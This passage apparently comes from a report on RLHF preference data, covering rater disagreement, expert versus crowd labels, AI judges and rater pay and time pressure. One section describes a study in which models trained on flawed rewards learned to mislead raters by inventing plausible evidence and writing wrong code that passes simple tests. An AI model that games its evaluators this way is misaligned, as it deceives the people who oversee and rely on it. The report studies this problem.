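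Agreement rates also can't be used to distinguish errors from differences in taste. Suppose nobody makes mistakes, but on every pair 17% of people prefer the less popular answer. Two random people will again agree 72% of the time, and a majority of three will pick the less popular answer 7.5% of the time. These numbers are the same as before, but the 17% is now the share of people with a minority preference instead of an error rate, and majority voting removes most of those preferences from the data.

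### Why raters disagree

To find out which explanation fits better, Zhang and colleagues read pairs on which raters disagreed. They counted a pair as disputed if raters preferred different answers and at least one rater preferred theirs more than slightly. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were disputed. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, raters on both sides considered their choice significantly better.

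Zhang and colleagues drew up a list of ten causes of disagreement from 100 disputed pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then applied the list to 50 new pairs from each dataset. The table gives the share of disputed pairs to which each cause applied. The columns add up to more than 100% because one pair can have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
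| Length of the answer | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level of the answer | 10% | 10% |
| Prompt open to more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because the model lacks an ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
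| Factual errors, broken output and similar faults | 14% | 24% |

In one disputed pair, the user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer discusses the factors to consider in 356 words, while the other is a 53-word reply that it depends on the person. In another pair, the user tells the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer describes what such a server does, and the other shows a command prompt for the user to type into. A rater could reasonably choose either answer in each pair, depending on what they think the user wanted.

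Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than errors. Their examples support this, but their percentages are weaker evidence than they look. Answers often differ in length even when everyone ranks them the same way, so showing that length causes disagreement would require knowing how often it differs in undisputed pairs. Zhang and colleagues also had to infer the reasons for disagreement from the answers, and their kappas for naming the causes were only 0.59 and 0.58. They may have missed some errors, since both raters and researchers can overlook a false statement in a fluent answer.

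Training a reward model can erase the disagreement between raters. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's combined scores, then measured the gap between the scores it gave to the two answers in each pair. The average gap was 1.57 points where raters agreed and 1.34 where they strongly preferred opposite answers. A language model trained against these scores is therefore rewarded almost as much for taking one side of a dispute as for giving an answer that everyone likes. Training the reward model on every individual vote instead of the majority label did not solve the problem.

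Sometimes people disagree about which answer is better even though they find both acceptable. Malaysia's independence, for example, can be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark answers as acceptable or not, instead of choosing the best. Three people judged three answers to each of 107 prompts. For 79% of prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority of the three raters. Choosing a single winner would treat the other accepted answers as failures.

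The 79% is less striking given that people accepted 65% of all answers. If each person had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support. The figure therefore isn't evidence that people were applying different cultural or historical perspectives, although some of their written reasons are. It does show that a forced choice can create disagreement between people who would be happy with either answer.

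### Do raters agree with themselves?

Asking a rater to make the same comparison twice can help separate errors from differences in taste. Raters would repeat their own choices only 72% of the time, the rate at which they agreed with each other, if random errors caused all the disagreement in the OpenAI data, but every time if stable tastes caused all of it.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, checked whether people rate similar prompts consistently in two public datasets. In PRISM, people score a model's answers from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people score how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. They used software to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).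 They argue that many of the labels used in RLHF don't express real preferences, because people will answer a question even when they have no opinion.

Neither percentage measures only rater error. In 70 of PRISM's 136 inconsistent pairs, the prompts were identical but the answers were not, so the person may have had a good reason to score them differently. In an appendix check with the same similarity threshold and a much larger pool, 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (55%) were inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues don't explain why this rate is nearly three times as high. The larger pool may contain more cases where different models answered the same prompt.

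The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs the prompts differ in ways that should affect the score. For example, one prompt asks how a school records grades, while its partner asks what personal details the school keeps, including names. In about 106 of the 240 cases counted as "inconsistent", the rater gave the higher score to the prompt that Ghafouri and colleagues also consider more harmful.

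The remaining three pairs give better evidence because each makes the same request in different words. On these, 47 of 281 ratings (16.7%) differed by more than 30 points between the two wordings. The share was 5% for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, but 24% for two requests for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person scored the reactor prompts 100 and 0. The average score was also 15 points lower for one wording than for the other, so the effect of wording was a shared bias rather than random noise.

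Some people in PRISM also scored the same model's identical answer to the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which these scores differed by at least 15 points. One person gave 10, 50 and 100 to the same polite reply to "Hello". The researchers judged 25 cases to be "non-attitudes", meaning the person had no real opinion. They attributed another 14 to preferences formed on the spot. For example, someone scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and then at 54, and that answer could seem balanced on one reading and evasive on another. Four cases looked like confusion or careless reading, and one looked like a real but unsettled view.

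These cases show that large reversals happen, but not how often, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for being inconsistent. To estimate a rate, we would also need to count the repeats that received similar scores. The categories depend on the researchers' judgment of whether anyone could have a preference about a given exchange. A person who scores a greeting at 100 and later at 10 may have no opinion about greetings or have misclicked.

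The most worrying result is that excluding inconsistent raters can change which prompts are labeled harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by how much random sets of the same person's scores varied, and treated a low ratio as a sign of consistency. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half did. They report that in simulated votes with five raters at a time, excluding inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict, harmful or not, on 18.6% of prompts.

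It's unclear which changed verdicts the 18.6% includes. According to the appendix, 17 verdicts changed when only the consistent half of raters voted, and 11 changed when only the inconsistent half did. The 18.6% matches the 17 if there were about 91 prompts, or the total of 28 if there were about 150. In the second case, excluding the inconsistent raters changed only 11% of verdicts. The simulation also excluded half of all raters, not just a few careless ones, and the changes didn't necessarily improve the verdicts.

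The consistency measure also penalizes raters for making distinctions. A rater who scores a mild privacy question at 10 and a serious one at 90 will look less consistent than one who gives both 90. Prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so a careful rater's scores should vary.

The link between strictness and consistency could also be a ceiling effect, since people who score near 100 have little room to vary. Dividing each person's variation within themes by their overall variation corrects for part of this. A rater who scores everything between 95 and 100 varies little within themes but equally little overall, and so gets a ratio near 1. But a strict rater who gives 100 to every prompt about harm to children and a range of scores elsewhere gets a ratio of zero for that theme, and so looks perfectly consistent. If the scale went up to 200, the same person might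 have spread those scores widely. Ghafouri and colleagues report no check for this. They could repeat the analysis without the themes in which scores pile up at 0 or 100, or test whether strict raters are also more consistent on exact repeats.

The exact 15-point threshold matters less. It is about one standard deviation of the differences between a person's scores, and other thresholds change the size of the result but don't eliminate it. In a looser set of similar PluriHarms prompts, 37% of pairs had scores at least 15 points apart, and 15% still had scores more than two of the rater's own standard deviations apart.

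Most preference data consists of choices rather than scores, and a rater whose scores change from day to day may still choose the same answer from a pair each time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers is sometimes easier than judging an abstract question, and that many raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They didn't train a reward model, so they don't show whether excluding inconsistent raters would improve one.

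Their practical proposal is sound regardless of these objections. Age, education, politics and the other traits they tested hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, so a developer can't screen out inconsistent raters in advance, but it can show raters about 5% of their items a second time, at least 20 items later. For an order of 10,000 single expert votes at the prices assumed earlier, 500 repeats would add about $35,000 to a bill of $690,000. The developer would then know how often its raters contradict themselves on the kind of comparison it is buying, which it can't learn from agreement between different raters.

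### Does it help to discard disputed items?

Many developers discard disputed pairs instead of finding out why raters disagreed, which raises the price of each pair they keep.

In 2023, Gooding and Mansoor tested how rater agreement in the training data affects reward models. They took four sets of 2,000 comparisons from the OpenAI summarization data: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a balanced range of agreement levels, and a random sample. The reward model trained on the balanced range was the most accurate on test comparisons, and the one trained on the lowest agreement was clearly the worst. The order was the same when they used the reward models to train a small summarizer and measured how closely its summaries matched the wording of human ones.

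The reward models had also learned different things. Gooding and Mansoor compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. For factual consistency, the correlation was 0.75 for the high-agreement model and 0.35 for the mixed one. The mixed model did better on coherence (0.54 to 0.35) and relevance (0.74 to 0.51). One reason could be that raters mostly agree that a false statement is bad, but disagree about how to organize a summary or what to leave out. If so, a reward model trained only on the agreed pairs would learn little about coherence and relevance.

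The experiment was small and covered a single task. The test comparisons were also a random sample of the same data, which favors training sets with a similar mix of easy and hard pairs. Random selection did nearly as well as the balanced range, so a developer with clean data has little reason to sort it by agreement. The case for removing the most disputed pairs is stronger when each pair has only one label. For the road-trip summaries, where raters split 11 to 11, a single label would be effectively random, but the reward model would be trained on it as if it were correct.

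If the developer keeps all 22 votes, the two sides cancel out and the reward model learns to score both summaries equally. The developer can tell from the equal scores that the pair is close, but not whether people are indifferent or strongly divided. Zhang and colleagues tried to capture this difference with a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. It was better than standard reward models at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones, by 0.16 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A developer could use such a model to find disputed pairs and handle each according to its cause, for example by correcting the label where someone missed an error, or by teaching the language model to ask a question where the prompt was unclear.

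Developers can also reduce disagreement by choosing raters who share their views. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, giving a "soft" rejection to candidates who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. High agreement among the remaining raters would partly reflect this screening. OpenAI was open that it wanted to align the model with its researchers' preferences, and that the raters' job was to apply those preferences to more prompts than the researchers could label. For that purpose, a label that departs from the researchers' view is an error, and discarding it makes sense. A developer who wants to know what the public prefers would lose some of the evidence by screening raters this way.

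## How do expert labels differ from crowd labels?

Developers who pay expert rates hope that experts will notice errors that crowd workers miss. But when an expert and a crowd worker prefer different answers, they may simply have different tastes. To learn how often a missed error explains the disagreement, researchers need both kinds of rater to judge the same answers, and few public datasets allow this.

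### Two experts and two crowd workers per comparison

MultiPref, the source of many of Zhang and colleagues' disputed pairs, contains 10,461 comparisons of answers from six language models. Two crowd workers and two experts judged each comparison, and any of them could call a tie.

MultiPref's standard for an "expert" was fairly low. Its raters came from Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Zhang and colleagues report that expertise was judged by education, such as whether a person had a bachelor's or graduate degree. A degree in biology is good evidence that someone can follow an answer about cells, but weaker evidence that they know whether a particular claim in it is true. There were also few raters, 189 according to Zhang and colleagues and 227 according to *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025). Each person therefore supplied about 200 labels, enough for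 individual habits to affect the results.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a preprint by one independent researcher who hasn't yet released the code, compares expert and crowd labels in MultiPref. Raters in the same pool often disagreed. The two experts gave different labels to 50.1% of items, leaving no majority. Jha therefore concentrated on the 2,885 items (27.6%) where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers did too. The pools gave different labels to 23.6% of these items, including cases where only one pool called a tie. They picked opposite winners on 9.2%.

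To use the remaining items, a researcher needs a rule for turning a split vote into one label. Jha tried several rules, and the results varied widely. In the table, A and B are the two answers in each pair.

| Rule for split votes | Pools give different labels | Pools pick opposite winners |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out items with a split vote | 23.6% | 9.2% |
| Count a split as a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% |
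| Choose B over a tie, and a tie over A | 36.6% | 9.4% |
| Choose A over a tie, and a tie over B | 49.8% | 16.8% |
| Choose A over B, and B over a tie | 44.9% | 29.8% |

The 2.5% and 9.2% figures refer to the same items. If a split vote counts as a tie, the two pools can pick opposite winners only where both are unanimous. They did so on about 265 items, which is 9.2% of 2,885 or 2.5% of 10,461.

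The 29.8% reversal rate depends heavily on the rule for breaking ties. The rule counts every split between A and B as A, even though labels favored B over A by 1.78 to 1. If both crowd workers prefer B and the two experts split between A and B, the experts are counted as choosing A. This counts as a reversal even though three of the four raters preferred B.

### How much of the difference comes from expertise?

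Even the 9.2% is hard to interpret, because two pairs of crowd workers would also sometimes pick opposite winners. Jha doesn't report how often, but we can estimate it by assuming that all four raters are the same kind of person and that everyone agrees on a tenth of the items. On the others, we assume each rater has a 60% chance of choosing the more popular answer, a 20% chance of choosing the other and a 20% chance of calling a tie.

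| | MultiPref | One kind of rater (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters in a pool disagree | 50.1% (experts) | 50% |
| Both pairs are unanimous | 27.6% | 27% |
| Unanimous pairs give different labels | 23.6% | 20% |
| Unanimous pairs pick opposite winners | 9.2% | 9% |

The assumed percentages make the first two rows match. The last two then come out close to Jha's results, although nobody in this example is an expert. The 9% would change if raters divided the remaining 40% differently between ties and the less popular answer, but the 20% would hardly change. Most of the difference between the pools could therefore be disagreement that any two pairs of people would show. Researchers could check this with MultiPref by measuring whether crowd workers agree with each other more often than with experts.

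Jha's second dataset also suggests that expertise is only part of the explanation. It comes from MT-Bench, an older test of chatbots, in which the people who built the benchmark and a group of recruited experts judged some of the same pairs. On the 246 items where each group agreed internally, the two groups gave different labels to 30.5% and picked opposite winners on 8.5%. They differed about as much as the experts and crowd workers in MultiPref, even though neither group consisted of crowd workers.

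Some evidence suggests that MultiPref's expert and crowd pools have different tastes or standards. Replacing expert labels with crowd labels changed the six models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Random disagreements would mostly cancel out over the roughly 3,500 comparisons that involve each model, leaving a typical change of about one point. The observed changes are small but larger than that, which suggests that the experts, or a few prolific raters, favored certain models.

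Jha found that experts and crowd workers gave different labels to 48.1% of items with the most closely matched models and 51.4% of items with the least closely matched. If the two pools differed mainly on close calls, the first figure should be higher than the second. These percentages include split votes and average about 50%, which fits one of the hypothetical rules in the table better than the rule Jha used for the ranking. The lack of the expected pattern may therefore reflect how Jha handled split votes more than how the raters differed.

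### Why the ranking hides disagreements

The expert and crowd pools ranked the six models in the same order, even though they often disagreed about individual pairs. This can happen because a win rate is an average. Suppose crowd workers prefer model X's answer to model Y's in 60 out of 100 comparisons. If experts reverse ten of these labels, five because X's answer contains an error and five because Y's does, X still wins 60 comparisons.

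A reward model trains on individual pairs, so it could learn different things from the two sets of labels. It would learn to penalize errors from the experts' ten labels, and to reward whatever made the flawed answers appealing, such as their length or confident tone, from the crowd's. Careless clicks would do less damage, because they tend to average out. Jha conjectures that the choice of rater pool affects reward models but didn't train any.

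Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref and found that the individual votes contain useful information that is lost in a majority label. They trained the reward model to put a wider gap between the scores of two answers when all four raters agreed. Its accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, rose by 3 percentage points. It matched the ordinary method with about 30% fewer pairs, although a developer needs several votes on each pair to measure agreement. They didn't separate the experts' votes from the crowd's, so their result supports keeping every vote but doesn't show whether experts are worth paying for.

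Rankings are also less stable than the MultiPref result suggests. Jha estimates that two models less than about 4.3 points apart have at least a 5% chance of swapping places when the rater pool changes. With six models spread evenly over the same range of win rates, the chance of at least one swap is 28%. It rises to 86% with ten models and almost 100% with twenty.

Jha trusts these figures because resampling the real data also gave 28% for six models. But the real models weren't evenly spread. One gap was 11.1 points, and the other four were between 0.8 and 2.9. Applying Jha's formula to those gaps gives just over 60%, so the match looks like a coincidence. Crowded rankings are still easier to disturb, but the exact probabilities are unreliable. A single swap between neighbors on a list of twenty also may not matter much.

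### Which pool do AI judges agree with?

Developers often test an AI judge by checking how often it agrees with people, so it matters which people they use. Jha had three AI judges compare 2,500 pairs from MultiPref, showing each pair in both orders. The first two columns below cover only the pairs on which a judge gave the same verdict in both orders. The last column covers all pairs and uses the analysis Jha chose in advance.

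| AI judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowd | Lean towards crowd | Lean towards crowd, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points | 2.6 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 points | 4.3 points |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 points | 2.2 points |

All three judges agreed more with the crowd. But the effect is smaller in the analysis chosen in advance, and for two of the judges its margin of error includes zero. Jha also reports that an earlier run of the second judge, on half as many pairs, did not meet the study's criterion for a replication.

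These models may lean this way because developers trained them on crowd workers' preferences, but Jha had no information about their training data. Another possible reason is that the expert labels are noisier, which would lower any judge's agreement with them. Jha rejects this second explanation because more consistent judges should then lean more, but the most consistent judge leaned the least. Rejecting it seems premature, since the three estimates have overlapping margins of error and the pattern disappears in the last column.

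The order of the answers and the format of the reply mattered far more than the choice of pool. When Jha swapped the answers, the least consistent judge reversed its verdict on 44.6% of pairs, and the other two did so on about 24%. When Jha changed only one judge's reply format, it gave the same verdict on just 47.2% of 500 items. A developer should fix these problems before worrying about a lean of a few points towards the crowd.

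### What changes when raters check the facts?

An older study shows more clearly what careful raters add. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, early 2024) tested the votes of ordinary users on the site now called Arena. Graduate students at UC Berkeley, serving as the "experts", rejudged 160 comparisons for each of two pairs of models without knowing which model wrote which answer. They checked the answers' claims with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each comparison.

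| Who was compared | GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B | GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Users and first expert | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Users and second expert | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| The two experts | 89.8% | 79.4% |

Chiang and colleagues report a gap of 5 to 10 percentage points between user-expert and expert-expert agreement, and attribute most of it to users' mistakes and missed factual errors. Their figure is about right for the Llama-2-13B and GPT-3.5-Turbo results combined, but the gap differs greatly between the two. With Llama-2-13B, the experts agreed with each other about 14 points more often than with users. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the difference was only about one point, and users agreed with the second expert more often than the first expert did.

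The win rates are consistent with users missing errors. GPT-4-Turbo, the stronger model in both pairs, won between 76% and 81% of comparisons according to users and between 82% and 89% according to the experts. People who overlook errors will sometimes vote for the weaker model's answer, which lowers the stronger model's win rate.

But these experts differed from the users in effort as well as knowledge. A user who spent four minutes looking up the same claims might have voted the same way. Those four minutes would cost $1.33 at the $20 an hour assumed earlier for crowd workers. The comparison doesn't show whether ordinary raters with more time and a search engine could find the same errors, which a developer would want to know before hiring specialists.

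The experts still disagreed on 10% to 20% of comparisons. Chiang and colleagues found that this was mostly because some prompts had no single correct answer. For example, two people can check every fact in two travel plans and still prefer different plans.

MultiPref's experts disagreed much more often, on half of all items. This may be partly because MultiPref's models were closer in quality than GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13B. The experts may also have checked fewer claims. These studies don't break agreement down by profession, so a developer can't learn from them how often two doctors or two therapists would choose the same answer.

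### Do confident answers hide errors?

Raters judge partly by how an answer sounds, especially when checking it takes work. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They told five models to summarize news articles, write product descriptions and explain how to do things, either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious and uncertain way. Crowd workers from Prolific, who didn't see the instructions about tone, then marked each answer for factual errors and six other faults. Hosking and colleagues carefully checked a sample of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

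| Tone of the answer | Answers with factual errors, according to crowd workers | According to Hosking and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

Crowd workers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The figures exclude refusals, which were much more common when Hosking and colleagues asked the model to be cautious. The remaining cautious answers were also shorter and made fewer claims, which may be why they had fewer errors.

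Hosking and colleagues checked 300 answers spread over five styles (the other two varied how complex the language was), so each percentage is based on about 60 answers at most and is less precise than it looks. The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three answers. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they concede that their own labels aren't strictly unbiased. However, the gap between their labels and the crowd's, about 16 points for ordinary answers and 22 for assertive ones, is much too large to explain this way.

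These raters weren't unusually careless. All had perfect approval ratings from earlier tasks, and when Hosking and colleagues deliberately paired an answer with the wrong prompt, the raters scored it lower over 97% of the time. They were instructed to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, but had little time to do so. They earned £0.60 for checking two answers, at a median rate of more than £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes checking both answers for seven kinds of error.

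Raters also showed a halo effect when they marked the mismatched answers as less factual, even though a true statement remains true under the wrong prompt. They seem to have formed an overall impression first and then judged the details to fit. A separate accuracy score may therefore not be an independent judgment of accuracy.

In another part of the study, Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowd workers mark errors while a second group scored overall quality. Refusals to answer lowered the quality score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. We can't tell from the crowd's own error labels whether this was because raters cared less about accuracy or because they missed so many errors. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work on HelpSteer2 in which a person's rating of an answer's correctness matched their rating of its overall quality almost perfectly. This suggests that raters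 do care about errors, at least the ones they notice, although a halo effect could produce the same match.

### What does RLHF do with the errors raters miss?

If a reward model learns from raters' mistakes, RLHF can train a language model to produce more answers like the ones that fooled the raters. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether this makes errors harder for people to find.

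For the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it against two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of such arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They hired 35 people through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was correct.

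The second task was programming. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they imitated how raters judge programs. In a trial, raters had usually tested a program on two or three simple inputs, so the training rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, then had ten minutes to judge each program. They could run it and write their own tests.

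The table shows how often raters accepted a wrong answer or program, and how often their judgments were wrong overall. For the first measure, Wen and colleagues used only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted, before → after RLHF | All judgments wrong, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
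| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy at either task, but raters approved their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the first row, the raters ended up less accurate than chance. Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward based on the correct answers. These models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the problem came from the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning in general.

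The raters kept trying after RLHF. They still used the full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on the programs than before. But the answers had become harder to judge. The reading model invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers, whereas before RLHF its arguments sometimes began by defending one option and ended up defending the other. The programming model wrote incorrect code that was harder to read but could pass every test a rater wrote.

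The programming raters' judgments also correlated more strongly with one another (0.63) than with the programs' correctness, as measured by the full set of tests (0.49). Raters who all try only a few simple inputs will accept the same bad programs, and this shared mistake can't be detected from agreement rates.

These raters had relevant skills, so the experiment doesn't support a simple contrast between experts who find errors and crowd workers who miss them. Wen and colleagues didn't compare raters of different ability or vary the time limit, which was severe for the reading task. Raters had three minutes, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. A literature professor would have had the same trouble. The models had only about 7 billion parameters, so their exact error rates may not apply to current models.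 But developers have reason to expect the same problem as long as a reward model learns from judgments that people can't properly check.

### When is an expert worth the price?

Expertise is most likely to change a label when one answer contains an error that a layperson wouldn't recognize or know how to look up, as may happen with medical advice or difficult code. Even then, the expert needs enough time to check the answer.

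In ordinary chatbot conversations, such errors seem to cause only a small part of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues estimate that raters disagreed on 39% of MultiPref's pairs, and that errors or similar faults contributed to 14% of those disagreements, or about 5% of all pairs. Length and formatting were more common causes, and subject expertise doesn't help a rater decide whether an answer should have headings.

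For these disputes, using experts mainly raises the price. At the prices assumed earlier, an expert comparison costs about $208 and a crowd comparison $9.40. If experts reverse the winner on 9.2% of pairs, each reversal costs almost $2,200 extra, even if the expert is always right. If a developer could find prompts on which experts would correct 30% of the winners, the extra cost per correction would fall to about $660.

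Crowd labels alone won't show which prompts need expert raters, because crowd workers can all accept the same confidently stated mistake. For each subject, a developer could have experts relabel 200 pairs that crowd workers have already labeled. At one expert vote per pair, this would cost about $14,000. Having new crowd workers relabel the same pairs would add about $600 and show how often labels change when the new rater isn't an expert. If experts reverse 20% of the original labels and the new crowd workers reverse 18%, the developer has little reason to pay for more experts in that subject.

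## How do low pay and time pressure affect the labels?

An expert's knowledge improves a label only if the expert has time to use it. A rater comparing two answers about a medicine can look up the doses or pick the answer that reads better, and the buyer receives only a click either way. If the vendor pays a fixed sum per task or enforces a short time limit, the rater does best by giving the fastest answer the vendor will accept. The rater may then skim for length, tone and formatting instead of checking facts, or copy a chatbot's verdict.

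### How a time limit changes hourly pay

Suppose a vendor pays $20 an hour and allows six minutes per comparison, so each comparison pays $2. A rater who spends all six minutes checking the answers earns the full $20 an hour. The vendor then halves the limit to three minutes, so each comparison pays $1. The table shows what three raters now earn per hour of actual work, depending on how the vendor applies the limit. The last row has no limit.

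| Pay rule | Checks for 6 minutes | Skims for 3 minutes | Copies a chatbot's verdict in 1 minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 per comparison | $10 | $20 | $60 |
| $20 an hour, for at most 3 minutes per comparison | $10 | $20 | $20 |
| $20 an hour, but nothing for a comparison that runs over | $0 | $20 | $20 |
| $20 an hour, no limit | $20 | $20 | $20 |

A rater who keeps checking earns at most half the advertised rate of $20. Paying per comparison also rewards raters for finishing well under the time limit.

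Without a time limit, raters can check carefully or dawdle without penalty, so vendors have a legitimate reason to set time targets. A target does little harm if it allows enough time for the checks the buyer wants. The Berkeley students who rejudged Chatbot Arena votes needed three to five minutes per comparison, using a search engine, and a specialist question could take much longer.

### What raters and companies report

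Much of the public evidence concerns Google's chatbot Bard, since renamed Gemini. Bloomberg Law's *Google’s AI Bot Trained by ‘Scared, Stressed, Underpaid’ Workers* (2023) describes thousands of contractors from Appen, Accenture and other companies who reviewed Bard's answers with minimal training, for as little as $14 an hour. Documents from the same investigation, which Fortune (2023) also published, show deadlines as short as three minutes. At $14 an hour, three minutes of work earns 70 cents, so if a vendor paid for only those three minutes, a rater who took five would earn $8.40 an hour.

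The raters' guidelines stated, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." They were to judge helpfulness from what they already knew or a quick web search, according to OnLabor (2023), a blog about labor law. Yet some answers gave doses of medicines or explained state laws. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* quotes a Google document warning that the answers might misrepresent the evidence or add information that wasn't in it.

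A rater who skipped the fact-check was therefore following instructions. This could be reasonable if other people rated accuracy separately. But if an answer with a wrong dose gets a high helpfulness rating and nobody corrects it, a model trained on that rating learns to give more answers like it.

Ed Stackhouse, an Appen rater, warned Congress in May 2023 that the speed of the work could make Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product. Google answered that it wasn't the raters' employer and that its suppliers set their pay, hours and tasks, as TechHQ's *Questionable ethics behind the training of the Google Bard AI?* reports. Google also said that the ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models" and were only one of the ways it promoted accuracy. The ratings could still affect the output indirectly, through a reward model or the choice of which version to release, so it is unclear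 whether Google used them as preference data.

A later dispute concerned raters at GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary that employs about 1,400 of them for Google, according to The Nation (2025). They used to be able to skip prompts that required expertise they lacked, such as coding or mathematics. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area*, which retells a TechCrunch story, reports that Google ended this. Raters now had to judge the parts they understood and note that they lacked the relevant knowledge. They could skip a prompt only if it was incomplete or contained harmful material that required a special consent form. One contractor asked whether skipping wasn't meant to pass the prompt to someone with more expertise. Google again replied that the ratings had no direct effect, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to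 fact-check Gemini's AI answers*.

The new rule may be reasonable, because someone without medical training can still tell whether an answer about heart disease is readable and covers what the user asked. But the developer has to keep the rater's note with the label and use it in training, or a layperson's guess about cardiology will count as much as a cardiologist's judgment.

Expert platforms pay more, but their raters also describe time pressure. *You Could Be Next* (2026), a report in The Verge and New York Magazine, draws on interviews with more than 30 people who produce AI training data. Nearly all said that the demands of Mercor projects grew while the time allowed and the pay shrank. Mercor dropped people who couldn't keep up and replaced them with new recruits.

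One of them, a television producer, said that software recorded his working time to the second. He saw colleagues mention on Slack that they had exceeded the time target on a difficult task, and the next day they were gone. He began to switch off the clock while he read instructions, and to finish long tasks unpaid. The time limit may not have damaged his data, because he did the extra work in his own time. But raters who do careful work unpaid have more reason to quit than those who skim.

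Bianet, a Turkish news site, interviewed a communications expert who had a similar experience on another project for a leading AI developer. The client sharply reduced the time per task, and she received no pay for assignments that ran over. The workforce tripled, and her billed hours fell from 20 a week to three in her last two weeks. The grading criteria kept changing, and team leaders rarely answered questions about them. She left after a little over two months.

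Pay has also fallen for simpler work. In November 2025, Mercor ended a project in which about 5,000 people tagged Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour, then invited them to what workers described as the same job for $16. Mercor called some of the reported details inaccurate, without specifying which, and stressed that its work is temporary and project-based, according to *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*, Briefly's summary of a Business Insider story.

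Most of these expert projects involved writing prompts, model answers and rubrics (lists of criteria for scoring an answer) rather than choosing between two answers. A short deadline could harm writing more because writing takes longer, or it could harm comparisons more because a careless choice is harder to spot.

### When raters ask a chatbot

Mercor caught contractors using AI to critique AI, and *You Could Be Next* describes a retail expert who also used AI for her work. She had to write requests that a model would fail at, and her target time fell from eight hours per task to five, then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to make her request harder for a model to answer. Then she asked another chatbot to check whether the result sounded AI-generated and, if so, make it sound more human.

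Data companies forbid raters from using chatbots to do their work, because they sell verified human judgment. Their employees say they constantly struggle to keep AI-written work out, but no reliable figures exist for how many preference labels come from chatbots. Cheating is also harder to detect in comparisons than in written work, which may contain phrases typical of a chatbot. A click on answer A looks the same whether the rater or a chatbot made the decision.

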